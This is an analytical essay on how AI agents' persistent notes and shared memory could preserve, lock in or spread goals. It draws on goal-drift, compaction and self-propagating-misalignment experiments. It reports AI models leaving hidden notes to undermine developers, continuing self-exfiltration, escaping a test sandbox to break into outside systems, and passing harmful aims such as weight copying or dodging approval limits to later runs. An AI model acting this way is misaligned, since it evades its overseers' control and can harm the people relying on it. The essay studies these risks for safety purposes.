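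Goal preservation also requires the agent to care about later runs. If γ were 0, later scores would drop out of all three sums, and even the realistic agent wouldn't mind what its successor wanted. For example, a purchasing agent that cares only about placing today's order gains nothing by protecting low cost as a goal for next month. Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to agents that already have a cross-run goal.

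A tester could offer an agent the line "Count every order as a perfect result" along with several harmless ones, and let it save whichever it liked. In half the trials, the tester would first explain how a later run that read the line would behave. If the agent saves the line only without the explanation, it probably failed to foresee the effect. If it saves the line even with the explanation, it either doesn't care about later runs or is happy to be judged by the new standard.

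### Why reflection might revise goals

Everitt's agents know exactly what they value, so any change to their goals looks like a loss to them. An agent with vague or conflicting instructions may have to work out what its goal is before it can protect it, and may end up with a different goal from the one its developers intended.

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes one way an agent could revise its goals. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to treat them as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo compares this with physicists' discovery that Newton's mechanics is a special case of general relativity. His main human example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about total welfare. That principle explains many of their original intuitions, and they reject those that conflict with it.

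Ngo sees the process as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means keeping the values one already has. Suppose the purchasing agent has ten rules about which suppliers to use, and finds that "buy from firms we have used before" would have led to the same choice as the rules in 95 of its last 100 orders. An agent that cares a lot about simplicity will adopt the principle and accept different choices in cases like the other five, while a more conservative agent will keep the ten rules.

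The results could be good or bad. According to Ngo, an AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value what people would want under ideal conditions, while one that values emotional connection and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. He worries that such shifts are hard to predict or detect. In the opposite process, value concretization, a broad value narrows. An AI that has learned to value acquiring resources might end up valuing only money if money were the only resource it ever dealt with. If the note "prefer supplier B" no longer includes its reason, it could have a similar effect on an agent that used to want low costs.

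Ngo was mostly thinking about changes to a model's weights during training. He expected early advanced AIs to systematize their values less than people do, partly because neural networks have more room than brains and so less need to simplify. Notes may bring back some of that need, because an agent that must fit its lessons into a short file has a practical reason to replace ten rules with one principle, even if its weights could easily hold all ten.

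In his 2025 essay on memory, Herd describes a related process that he calls "value crystallization". An agent that reflects on its beliefs and values, and remembers its conclusions, might gradually make them more coherent. In the extreme case, it would reach reflective stability, where further reflection no longer changes what it values. Unlike systematization, which concerns what the values turn into, crystallization concerns how settled they become. Herd thinks the outcome could be good or bad and may depend heavily on the path the agent takes.

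The order in which an agent meets hard cases could affect which goal it favors. Suppose the company has asked the purchasing agent both to keep costs low and to support small suppliers. If the first hard case involves a tiny saving and a struggling local firm, the agent may write "small suppliers come first." If it involves a huge saving and a firm that hardly needs the order, the agent may write "cost comes first." The agent then approaches the next case with that rule already in its notes. Without notes, it would weigh the two goals afresh in each run and might decide differently each time.

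### What would set off such reflection?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post about models that go on learning during use, lists several triggers. One is conflicting goals. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and it may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. Another is unfamiliar situations, where people may have no clear preferences, so the agent has to reason about what they would endorse.

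Developers may also invite reflection. The post quotes Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's intended values. Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine those values carefully and find that it genuinely endorses them, and asks to hear about it if Claude comes to disagree. The post takes Anthropic to believe that values hold up better once a model has reflected on them. If so, some reflection should make a model's goals more stable. The risk is that the model reaches a conclusion its developers didn't expect.

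The remaining trigger is a change in the agent's understanding of the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He then argued that no sharp boundary separates one's future self from other people, and that it makes no sense to care greatly about one and not at all about the other. An agent might reason the same way about its later runs, which could weaken its concern for them or extend that concern to other agents.

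If an agent saves a conclusion about its goals in its notes, that conclusion can affect every run in which the agent reads it, so even rare reflection can matter. An agent that questions its instructions and saves what it decides in one of every 1,000 runs will do so five times, on average, over 5,000 runs.

### Could an agent reflect only on its methods?

One reply is that an agent can think hard about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth achieving. Omohundro's argument supports this, because an agent that talks itself out of minimising cost will do worse at minimising cost. Developers could also train agents not to question their instructions.

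The post on continual learning accepts part of this reply. It argues that planning still requires an agent to question its subgoals, so even an agent built purely for competence will learn how to question a goal. The purchasing agent may ask why it collects three quotes for every order and see that it does so to find the lowest price. It could then ask why it wants the lowest price. The post says it is less obvious whether an agent would go on to question its highest goals.

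The purchasing agent wants the lowest price because the company asked for it, and an agent that treats the company's request as final can stop there. The reply is therefore convincing when the request is clear. It is weaker when the company has asked for two conflicting things, because the agent must decide how much each matters before it can choose a method. The person who gave the instructions could often settle this in a sentence, but an agent working alone for weeks may not be able to ask. It will probably record its own answer so that it doesn't have to work it out again.

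Both pressures can therefore act on the same agent. It may first have to revise a vague goal into a definite one, and only then have something definite to protect. This would be worrying if the revision went badly, because the agent would then be protecting a goal that nobody gave it.

### What models have done

There is little direct evidence about either pressure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version of Opus 4 sometimes left hidden notes for later instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. The model did this under instructions that invited such reasoning, and Apollo thought the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying that early version (Fortune, 2025).

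This shows that a model could think of using notes to influence its successors. It is little evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary work, since the instructions encouraged that kind of thinking. The motive is also unclear. The model may have been protecting something it valued or playing a role the instructions suggested.

Another passage of the system card makes the second possibility more plausible. According to the passage, which is quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, an early version of the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research. Anthropic thought this probably happened because the model had trained on published transcripts of that research. A model trained on many stories about AIs passing messages to their later selves could write such a message without having a goal of its own to preserve.

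Later that year, Anthropic argued in its pilot risk report (2025) that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This is Anthropic's judgment of its own models. It concerns how much harm they might do, so it could be correct even if a model occasionally tried to influence its later runs.

Evidence of revision is weaker still. Herd mentions reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model, often under the name Nova, claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Some people suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature contributed to these claims. Herd calls these signals noisy and says he had not looked into them closely. A user who enjoys such conversations could steer the model towards them, and the saved memories would then record the user's interests as much as any reflection by the model.

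The system card also describes behavior closer to goal preservation, though the model may have had no motive to preserve a goal. According to the passage Willison quotes, once Claude Opus 4 believed it had already started a viable attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic attributes this to excessive deference to the user, because in these tests the model was treating a past instance of itself as its user. If that is right, a later run may obey an earlier one as it would obey a person, even if it doesn't share the earlier run's goal. As with the note about supplier B, a tester could check this by telling the later run that no user wrote the text left by the earlier one.

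## Could notes fix an agent's goals in place?

Suppose a run of the purchasing agent writes "keep choosing the lowest cost, whatever else you read" in its notes, whether to protect its goal or just to save later runs some thought. The line might still decide purchases in five years, or it might have no effect by the end of the week. Goal lock-in is a state in which an agent's goals resist later change, whether by drift, by reflection or by people. For a note to bring that about, five conditions have to hold:

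- The note survives with its meaning intact.
- The program loads it in the runs where it matters.
- Later runs read it as its writer intended.
- The model's trained dispositions let it govern what the agent does.
- Nobody removes it.

If each of the five conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding for a year, the chance that the note would still influence the agent at the end would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In practice, the conditions affect one another. A file that loads at the start of every run is more likely to have an effect than one buried in an archive, but a person would also look there first.

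### How fast a rewritten note decays

An agent that summarises its own summaries risks losing a note's meaning with each rewrite. If an agent keeps the meaning with probability 0.98 at each rewrite, the meaning survives 50 rewrites with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. For an agent that keeps it with probability 0.999, the figure is about 0.95. Someone who checked a handful of summaries from each agent would probably find them equally reliable, but the first has an even chance of losing the meaning within about 34 rewrites, and the second within about 690.

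How long 50 rewrites take depends on the program. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran frontier models on long programming and research tasks. When they forced compaction at 160,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per task on average, so 50 rewrites would take two to four tasks. At 380,000 tokens, no model averaged more than two compactions per task, so 50 rewrites would take at least 25 tasks.

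Measured survival rates are lower than either assumption. In one of Salle and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to rebuild a program it could run without seeing the source code. The first message gave three rules: don't copy the original, stay off the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt for each summary asked the agent to keep constraints.

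In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 project constraints, such as deploying only to EU regions, into a simulated 88-turn conversation. The model kept 91% of them after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. The table shows both results as average rates per rewrite, extrapolated to 50 rewrites.

| Case | Kept per rewrite | Kept after 50 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
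| Assumed | 0.999 | 95% |
| Assumed | 0.98 | 36% |
| Salle and colleagues, over 30 summaries | 0.93 | 3% |
| Zahn and Chana, over 3 rounds | 0.77 | 0.0002% |

The two measured rows probably understate how well a sturdy note would survive. In the test by Salle and colleagues, the first summary lost 31% of the rules and each later one lost about 6% of those remaining, perhaps because the rules that are easiest to drop go first. The averages also hide large differences between models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules out of three, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Zahn and Chana compressed their conversation very heavily (31-fold by the third round), and they are promoting a rival method that stores exact records.

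Summaries preserve some kinds of instruction better than others. Salle and colleagues took 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. Overall, 81% were kept. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest this is because a summary keeps what the agent needs in order to continue, and the agent can continue without its restrictions.

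This matters for lock-in because many goals come with limits. For example, an agent might write the note "move orders to local suppliers, but don't touch existing contracts." If the aim and the limit were lost independently at these rates, one compaction would have about a 35% chance (0.938 × 0.368) of keeping the aim but dropping the limit.

Training could slow the decay. *RECAP* (2026) rewards a model for writing summaries that lead it to behave as it would with the full context, rather than only for completing the task. This should help most with instructions that often affect behaviour. A goal that applies only in rare situations might still disappear, since leaving it out wouldn't change the model's behaviour in most training tasks.

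### What exact copying preserves

A program that copies a file word for word avoids this loss altogether. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) builds on that fact to argue that goals could last for millions of years. Its subject is institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Such an institution could store its goals digitally in many places and compare the copies. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability

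$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

and the majority of five with probability of about 0.00001.

An agent's standing instruction file already gets most of this benefit, because ordinary computers copy text almost perfectly. The method would help much less with summaries, because it requires errors in the copies to be independent, and three summaries by the same model are likely to omit the same rule for the same reason.

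Perfectly preserved text can still change in effect. Forethought points out that error correction doesn't protect against changes that arise when a system processes its data correctly. An AI has to keep learning about the world, and its goals depend on concepts whose meaning may shift as it learns. "Buy from local suppliers" picks out different firms after the company moves from Manchester to Lisbon, even if the text stays the same. Writing also leaves a lot out. Forethought gives the example of the Bible, which doesn't record enough of its writers' views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas raised by new technology.

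Forethought proposes storing a whole mind that understands the goal. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the mind, which hasn't had time to drift. The institution can also give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers.

A note-writing agent has a crude version of this, because every run starts from the same weights. But several of Forethought's other assumptions fail:

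- Forethought assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the stored goal. Nobody has shown that current models reliably pursue whatever goal their notes contain.
- The institution keeps its own interpreter. The purchasing agent doesn't choose its weights, and a new model may read "lowest cost" as the total cost of ownership where the old one read it as the purchase price.
- The institution can shield its AIs from arguments that might change their values, and could even halt philosophy. The purchasing agent has to read whatever its users and suppliers send.
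- The institution has uncontested military and economic power, while the agent's files usually sit on a computer that someone else controls.

Forethought also argues that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely, and it is less sure about preventing drift than about storing information.

### Notes that no run looks up

Even an exact copy of a goal has no effect in a run that never loads it. Standing instruction files largely solve this problem, but notes that the agent has to search for are less dependable. Zahn and Chana tested a search that compares texts by meaning. Among records that meant nearly the same thing, it ranked the right one first only 20% of the time. A purchasing agent with hundreds of similar notes about suppliers could easily retrieve the wrong one.

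The agent also has to know that there is something to look for, and an agent that has lost the instruction to use local suppliers has no particular reason to search for it. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where the file was. This didn't clearly improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one set of research tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the file helped agents keep the rules, so the evidence about forgotten goals is indirect.

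### Notes that later runs misread

A later run may give a note more weight than its writer intended. One reason, according to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), is that after compaction an agent can't tell its own plans from facts established by its environment. In the paper's survey of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, most asked for decisions and next steps. If one run is only considering a switch to local suppliers, its summary may list "move orders to local suppliers" as the next step, and the following run may treat that as settled.

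Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often summaries add new rules. Small open-weight models did simulated office and coding tasks, while a separate ledger recorded which actions they were allowed to take. Partway through each task, the model wrote a summary, and a new instance continued with only the summary and the developer's instructions. In one set of new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained a restriction that the ledger didn't support, while 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively, contained an unsupported permission.

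These rates are low for a single summary but add up over a long chain. If each summary independently has a 2.4% chance of containing an invented restriction, the chance that at least one of 50 contains one is 1 − 0.976⁵⁰, or about 70%. Most invented restrictions would presumably decay like other notes, unless the agent copied one into a file it loads every time.

Invented permissions seem to have affected what the next instance did. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still described it as approved. The new instance took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 continuations from summaries with false permissions, compared with 7 of 120 when Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler. Chu pooled these results after seeing them, so they are only suggestive. For invented restrictions, the main planned test showed no clear effect. The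 new instance asked for approval in 126 of 148 continuations with the restriction and in 119 without it. In many of these cases, it may simply not have known which target it was allowed to act on.

The developer's instructions also influenced what the models wrote. Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that stated where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

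### Does text in the context hold an agent to a goal?

A note that survives and reaches the right run still has to outweigh everything else in the context. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with an agent that managed investments for a fictional company. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, gave the agent a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

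The researchers measured goal drift by comparing the share of its budget that the agent put into suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score would be 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and averaged each result over 20 versions of the simulation. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions.

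Drift became minimal when the researchers strengthened the wording, adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other. The phrase "whatever else you read" might strengthen the purchasing agent's note in the same way, though a model may give less authority to its own notes than to a system prompt.

Strong wording wasn't always enough when the agent had to switch goals. In another experiment, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents more often kept old stocks they should have sold than bought new ones of the wrong kind.

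Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. To check whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift instead, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. That suggests imitation, but an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing any other goal. Most of the correlations behind the imitation explanation also weren't statistically significant.

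Appeals to the models' trained dispositions to be helpful, harmless or honest also worked better in the emails than blunt demands for a change. One such appeal was the argument that higher profits would help pension funds. A note should therefore keep a goal in place more firmly if the goal matches what the model already tends to do than if it goes against the model's training.

### Records that carry a goal forward, or replace it

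Newer models drifted much less in the trading experiment. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under similar pressure for 30 steps, with ten versions of the simulation. Gemini and Claude ran both with and without extended reasoning. All five models kept to the goal of maximising profits, apart from minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

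The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. The system prompt still included the instruction to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally moved further from the goal. With extended reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had difficulty acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

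Some of this may be inertia. Menon and colleagues scored the whole portfolio, so a model that took over had to sell what GPT-4o mini had bought before its score could reach zero. In a longer experiment where the goal switched partway through, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected this within ten steps. GPT-5-mini had also done worse in the first takeover test when the system prompt lacked an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including stocks the agent already held, so it may have misunderstood the task rather than adopted another goal.

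The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the agents to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to treat the sickest first. When models took over from GPT-4o mini in this setting, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. Patients also leave the queue, so the new model has less of the earlier model's work to undo.

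The test closest to goal lock-in used a model's own record of its actions. Each model spent 15 steps maximising profits. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions and let the model continue for 10 more steps with its earlier actions still in the context. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch, while Claude with extended reasoning mostly succeeded.

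So a written record can keep an agent pursuing an aim that its developer has withdrawn. It can also replace an aim that the developer still wants, as GPT-4o mini's record did. Arike and colleagues also found hints that a record can help an agent keep its intended aim. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than from its own, and Claude drifted somewhat more when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of those differences weren't statistically significant, but their direction fits the later results.

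A file that states the right goal may therefore not be enough to keep the purchasing agent on it. If the agent's context also contains 50 past orders in which it paid extra for speed, those orders could outweigh the file's line about low cost. Similarly, if the company later decides to put speed first, 50 cheap orders could outweigh the new instruction. In either case, the agent may be treating its past orders as evidence of what the company wants. A version of the supplier test could check whether it is.

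These results have limits as evidence about notes. The models read full records of a simulation, which compaction would normally shorten, and they faced a choice between two clear goals. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. A handful of retrieved examples might influence an agent less than 30 consecutive steps, or more if the agent had saved them as patterns to follow.

### What the agent would have to control

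An agent that can edit its own standing instruction file, such as OpenClaw's agent, can already record a goal durably and make sure that most runs see it. The other conditions depend on things that agents don't normally control.

| Condition | What an agent can do now | What more it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The note survives | Save exact text in a file | A way to stop later runs from rewriting it |
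| The program loads it | Use a file that loads every time | Control over the program's settings |
| Later runs read it as intended | Add reasons and examples | A say in which model reads it |
| Trained dispositions let it govern | Word the goal strongly | Influence over the model's training |
| Nobody removes it | Keep extra copies, if it has access | Power to block or reverse people's edits |

To fix an agent's goal in place, a file must be protected from edits by later runs. In OpenClaw, any later run that sees a reason to change the goal can edit SOUL.md. A line such as "never edit this file" works only if later runs follow it. Reliable protection would have to come from the program, for example by making the file read-only. People can set that up today, but an agent that could do it alone could also prevent people from changing the file.

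The agent needs less power to fix its goals in place if nobody is paying attention. If the company keeps the same model and has no reason to check, a forgotten line in a file that loads every morning can shape the agent's purchases for years. Anyone who found the line could delete it, so the goal isn't fully locked in, but until then the company's orders would be much the same as if it were.

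## Which goals spread when many copies of a model share a memory?

A forgotten line in one agent's file affects only that agent's orders. But suppose a company runs a copy of the purchasing agent in each of its 1,000 branches, and all the copies read and write one store of notes. A run in Leeds can then warn the run in Bristol about a problem it found with a supplier, which is a good reason to share memory. A note about what the agents should aim for can spread the same way. Later runs will copy some notes into new ones and ignore others, so the aims that become common may not be the ones most runs started with.

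### Mallen's argument

Alex Mallen argued in May 2025 that dangerous aims could have an advantage in spreading between copies of a model that share a memory. His post, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, appeared on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. "Memetic" describes ideas that spread by being copied, usually from person to person but here from one run of a model to another.

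Mallen considers a model that behaves well almost all the time. In a few unusual situations, a run forms a long-term aim that it could advance by gaining influence. That run can't achieve the aim alone, so it has a reason to write notes that lead later runs to adopt it. A run that aims only to finish its task has no such reason. Later runs that adopt the long-term aim then have the same reason to pass it on, so an aim that was rare at first may become common. Mallen adds that many aims of this kind are dangerous.

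Mallen's example is an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare, meaning the interests that AIs themselves may have. Usually it does something minor about this, such as replacing filler text with more pleasant text. Occasionally it writes a prominent note to make later runs care more about AI welfare. It writes the note in a form that people can't read because it expects the developer to object to the cost. The concern might eventually become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company, for instance by corrupting the data used to train future models. Mallen says the AI's motives may be justifiable.

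He called the risk speculative. He knew of no clear example, and he wasn't sure whether such values would spread through a memory bank, shared context or continued training. In a later post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he describes ambitious long-term goals as "sticky" and says the spread of misalignment during use is the most plausible near-term way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developer's aims. He still considers it quite unlikely with current models, because they are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning.

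### How many successors does a note have?

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person goes on to infect, and one can ask the same about notes. If n runs read a note, a share a of them adopt its aim, and a share c of those write a similar note, the average number of successors is

$$R = n \times a \times c.$$

Suppose 20 runs read a note, 10% adopt its aim, and 40% of those write a similar note. Then R, the average number of new notes each note leads to, is 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8. On average, each round produces fewer notes than the last, and the aim dies out after about five notes, including the original. If 15% adopt the aim instead, R is 1.2, and the 20th round produces about 38 notes on average. R equals 1 when 12.5% adopt the aim, so slightly more persuasive wording could determine whether the aim spreads.

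Whether an aim spreads also depends on luck. If every reader decides independently, a single note with R = 1.2 still has about a two in three chance of dying out, because its first few readers may all ignore it. But if ten runs form the same aim separately, the chance that it dies out all ten times is about 2%. A company with thousands of runs a day therefore gives a rare aim many chances to spread. Readers also probably don't decide independently, since copies of one model tend to react alike. If one run adopts an aim after reading a note, most runs in similar situations may adopt it too.

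Mallen's argument is mainly about c. Wanting an aim to succeed in the long term gives a run a reason to pass it on, but doesn't make the next reader more likely to accept it. Ordinary runs also write plenty of notes, because their developers tell them to record useful lessons. The table compares three notes using invented percentages.

| Note | Runs that read it | Share that adopt it | Share of those that write a similar note | Successors |
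|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Help move every branch to local suppliers, and pass this on" | 20 | 10% | 40% | 0.8 |
| The same aim with a better argument | 20 | 15% | 40% | 1.2 |
| "Split large orders to avoid the approval limit" | 20 | 60% | 15% | 1.8 |

The last note spreads fastest, even though no run needs to care whether others learn the trick. The trick is also a bad habit, since the company presumably had a reason for the approval limit. Harmful aims other than long-term ones could therefore become common too.

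The number of copies that read a note depends on the program. If all 1,000 copies load it at the start of a run, an adoption rate above 0.25% raises R above 1. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the rules for what enters a shared memory as a form of selection. OpenClaw's dreaming process also selects notes within a single agent's memory, favouring those the agent often recalls. A general aim like "always support local firms" might therefore be favoured over a precise fact about one supplier.

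### The dispute over long-term aims

A commenter on Mallen's post argued that selection should be milder in use than in training. Reinforcement learning strongly favours whatever earns reward, while a store of text notes changes more slowly and, the commenter expected, in more benign ways. If training hasn't produced a model that seeks power, notes probably won't either. The commenter acknowledged that this argument is weaker if the developer worked hard to prevent such behaviour in training but did nothing about it in use. On this view, harmful notes in the near future will probably spread faults already seen in training, such as careless work or cheating to get a high score.

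The commenter also thought that notes promising quick results would beat those promising slower ones, because selection over longer periods allows fewer rounds. A program that keeps notes according to how well they help six-month projects completes four rounds of selection in two years, while one that judges notes by each day's results completes about 730. A run with a long-term aim could copy whatever makes the short-term notes successful, but the commenter considered this as unnatural as a model behaving well in training only to protect its aims.

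Mallen replied that he expected dangerous aims to arise from an especially ambitious task or from an agent's reflection on its values, not because selection could find them more easily. Once an agent is in use, its work also persists after the run, and later runs can help or harm the same project, which gives the agent more reason to care about its successors. During training, by contrast, almost nothing an agent does affects the world after the episode, except through changes to its weights.

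Mallen gave the example of an agent that is working on ways to supervise AIs and notices a way to cheat for a higher score. If it works honestly, selection may replace it with a version that cheats. It could instead try to protect its aims so that it can continue the honest work. Mallen expects this behaviour to become more natural if developers train agents on the job, because each update would then affect a project the agent is still working on.

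In his view, a model might also start out caring only about its score on the current task. It would then have no interest in spreading its habits to other runs, even if this would help those habits survive. A run with a long-term aim might be the first to see the opportunity. Another commenter added that many copies could specialise in different work over weeks or months. Most would probably remain benign, but having more copies makes it more likely that one becomes misaligned and influences the rest.

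The critic eventually accepted that agents in use would think about long-term consequences more naturally than agents in training. But a harmful note must also persuade its readers to scheme, which means pursuing the aim while hiding it from people. The critic thought this would be very difficult as long as the weights remain those of a model like Claude or GPT, and doubted that even a deliberate search could find text that would make current models scheme. The critic agreed that the danger could be greater if future memories aren't text.

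Mallen agreed in turn that a model that finishes training without such aims is less likely to acquire them from notes. But he didn't think this made their spread through notes a smaller risk than scheming that begins in training. They still disagree about how easily a model can pick up a harmful aim from text, and whether that aim would survive competition from notes that bring quicker results.

Mallen's point about persistent work explains why a run might write the first note, but it doesn't show that later runs will adopt the aim. The critic's point about competition depends on how much room the memory has. A large store can hold both a shortcut for today's order and a plan for next year, and each can spread if its R is above 1. If the program loads only 200 lines at the start, the shortcut may displace the plan. Notes that are useful every day then have an advantage, unless a run attaches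 the long-term aim to one of them.

### Experiments on passing aims through memory

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SEABench, ran an experiment that bears on whether text can lead an otherwise well-behaved run to do harm. Each test in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* used two runs. The developer's instructions gave the first run a harmful or unwanted aim. This run could write to a persistent memory but lacked the means to act on the aim. The second run had neutral instructions, an unrelated task and the means to carry out the harmful action. The researchers counted a success only if the first run's notes carried the aim and the second run acted on it.

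Across ten models and 20 scenarios, this happened in 58% of trials when the first agent's instructions stated the aim explicitly, and in 18% when they described only its values and beliefs. The latter rate ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never happened when the first run's instructions were also neutral. This supports Mallen's premise that runs with such aims write notes that other runs don't.

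The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers searched automatically for instructions that produced the behaviour in each model and scenario, then tested the best ones. In the values-only version, an AI judge rejected instructions that told the agent to save its aims. However, one set of instructions that passed described the agent as keeping working notes because similar environments will recur. An agent with those instructions already has a reason to leave notes, whatever else it values.

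These results weaken the critic's claim that fixed weights offer strong protection, since neutral runs did take harmful actions after reading text. But the later runs may not have been scheming. In one scenario, the first run treated a wiki folder as a security risk and left a note saying it should be removed. A later run, whose user had asked it to save some code changes, read the note and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating guides. That run may have just believed the note. To check, a tester could tell the later run that the folder is safe before it acts, as in the supplier test.

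Later runs also didn't always seem to pursue the aim strategically. They attempted the harmful action in 72% of trials with a suitable opportunity, but also in 32% of trials without one. An agent waiting for its chance would have held back more often. Some of these runs were perhaps just following the note.

Notes can influence later runs for a long time. Das, Tay and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated runs between the run that wrote a note and the run that read it, using ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight of these the memory grew substantially, and in five of the eight the harmful action remained about as common as at the start. The intervening runs could add notes but not delete them, which helped the original survive. Even so, the aim faded in the three most harmful scenarios. In one, the eleventh run added a warning that the earlier note was malicious, and later runs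 stopped acting on that note. A shared memory can therefore spread the rejection of an aim as well as the aim.

A model that rarely writes harmful notes could also become less safe if it shares a memory with a model that writes them freely. In one scenario, the goal was to copy a model's weights to an outside computer. This goal passed from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol to another in one of eight trials, but from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5.6 Sol in five of eight. In many such cases, the stronger model rarely wrote the harmful note but readily acted on one it found.

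The experiment doesn't give a value for R because each test had one writer and one reader. It measured whether the reader acted on the note, not whether the reader then wrote a similar note for others. If readers obey such notes without passing them on, the goal reaches only the runs that load the original note. That could still be many runs if they all load the same file.

Zewen Liu (2026) studied a milder habit in *Memory Contagion*. An evaluator that preferred long answers selected the examples for a memory store, and an agent that had never interacted with this evaluator then used the store to answer new questions. With an older DeepSeek model, the agent's scores for answer length differed clearly from those of an agent with an unbiased store. The difference shrank by 84% when a model summarised the examples first, so compaction may weaken some habits, just as it weakens some instructions.

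A newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect, though Liu tested Claude only once. A preference for citing authorities did not pass in any of the 15 controlled runs. The measured effect in these cases was exactly zero, which is a little odd, since different notes would normally change a model's answers at least slightly, so the measure may have missed small effects. The results still suggest that whether a habit spreads depends on both the habit and the model.

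Neither experiment followed an aim or habit through several generations of notes, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that did so in a memory shared by many runs. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines how, in simulated populations of models, repeated alignment tests can make deceptive beliefs permanent when those beliefs score well. It models selection among beliefs but does not measure what agents write to one another.

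### Spread outside experiments

In the closest real case, agents improvised a shared memory. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been unable to solve their tasks and were looking for the solutions online. According to Das, Tay and colleagues, the agents had turned an internal package registry into a message board, where agents in separate runs left notes that later agents built on.

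This fits the critic's expectation that shared notes would spread cheating before they spread a desire for power. It also shows how much damage a short-term aim can do. However, the agents were all in a cybersecurity evaluation, so many may have wanted to find the solutions before they read the message board. If so, the board mostly spread a method for achieving an aim they already had.

Mallen's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. Mallen thinks the trait spread between runs through the internet. But runs with the same weights and instructions can misbehave in the same way without copying one another, so the case supports his view only to the extent that Grok was responding to earlier MechaHitler posts.

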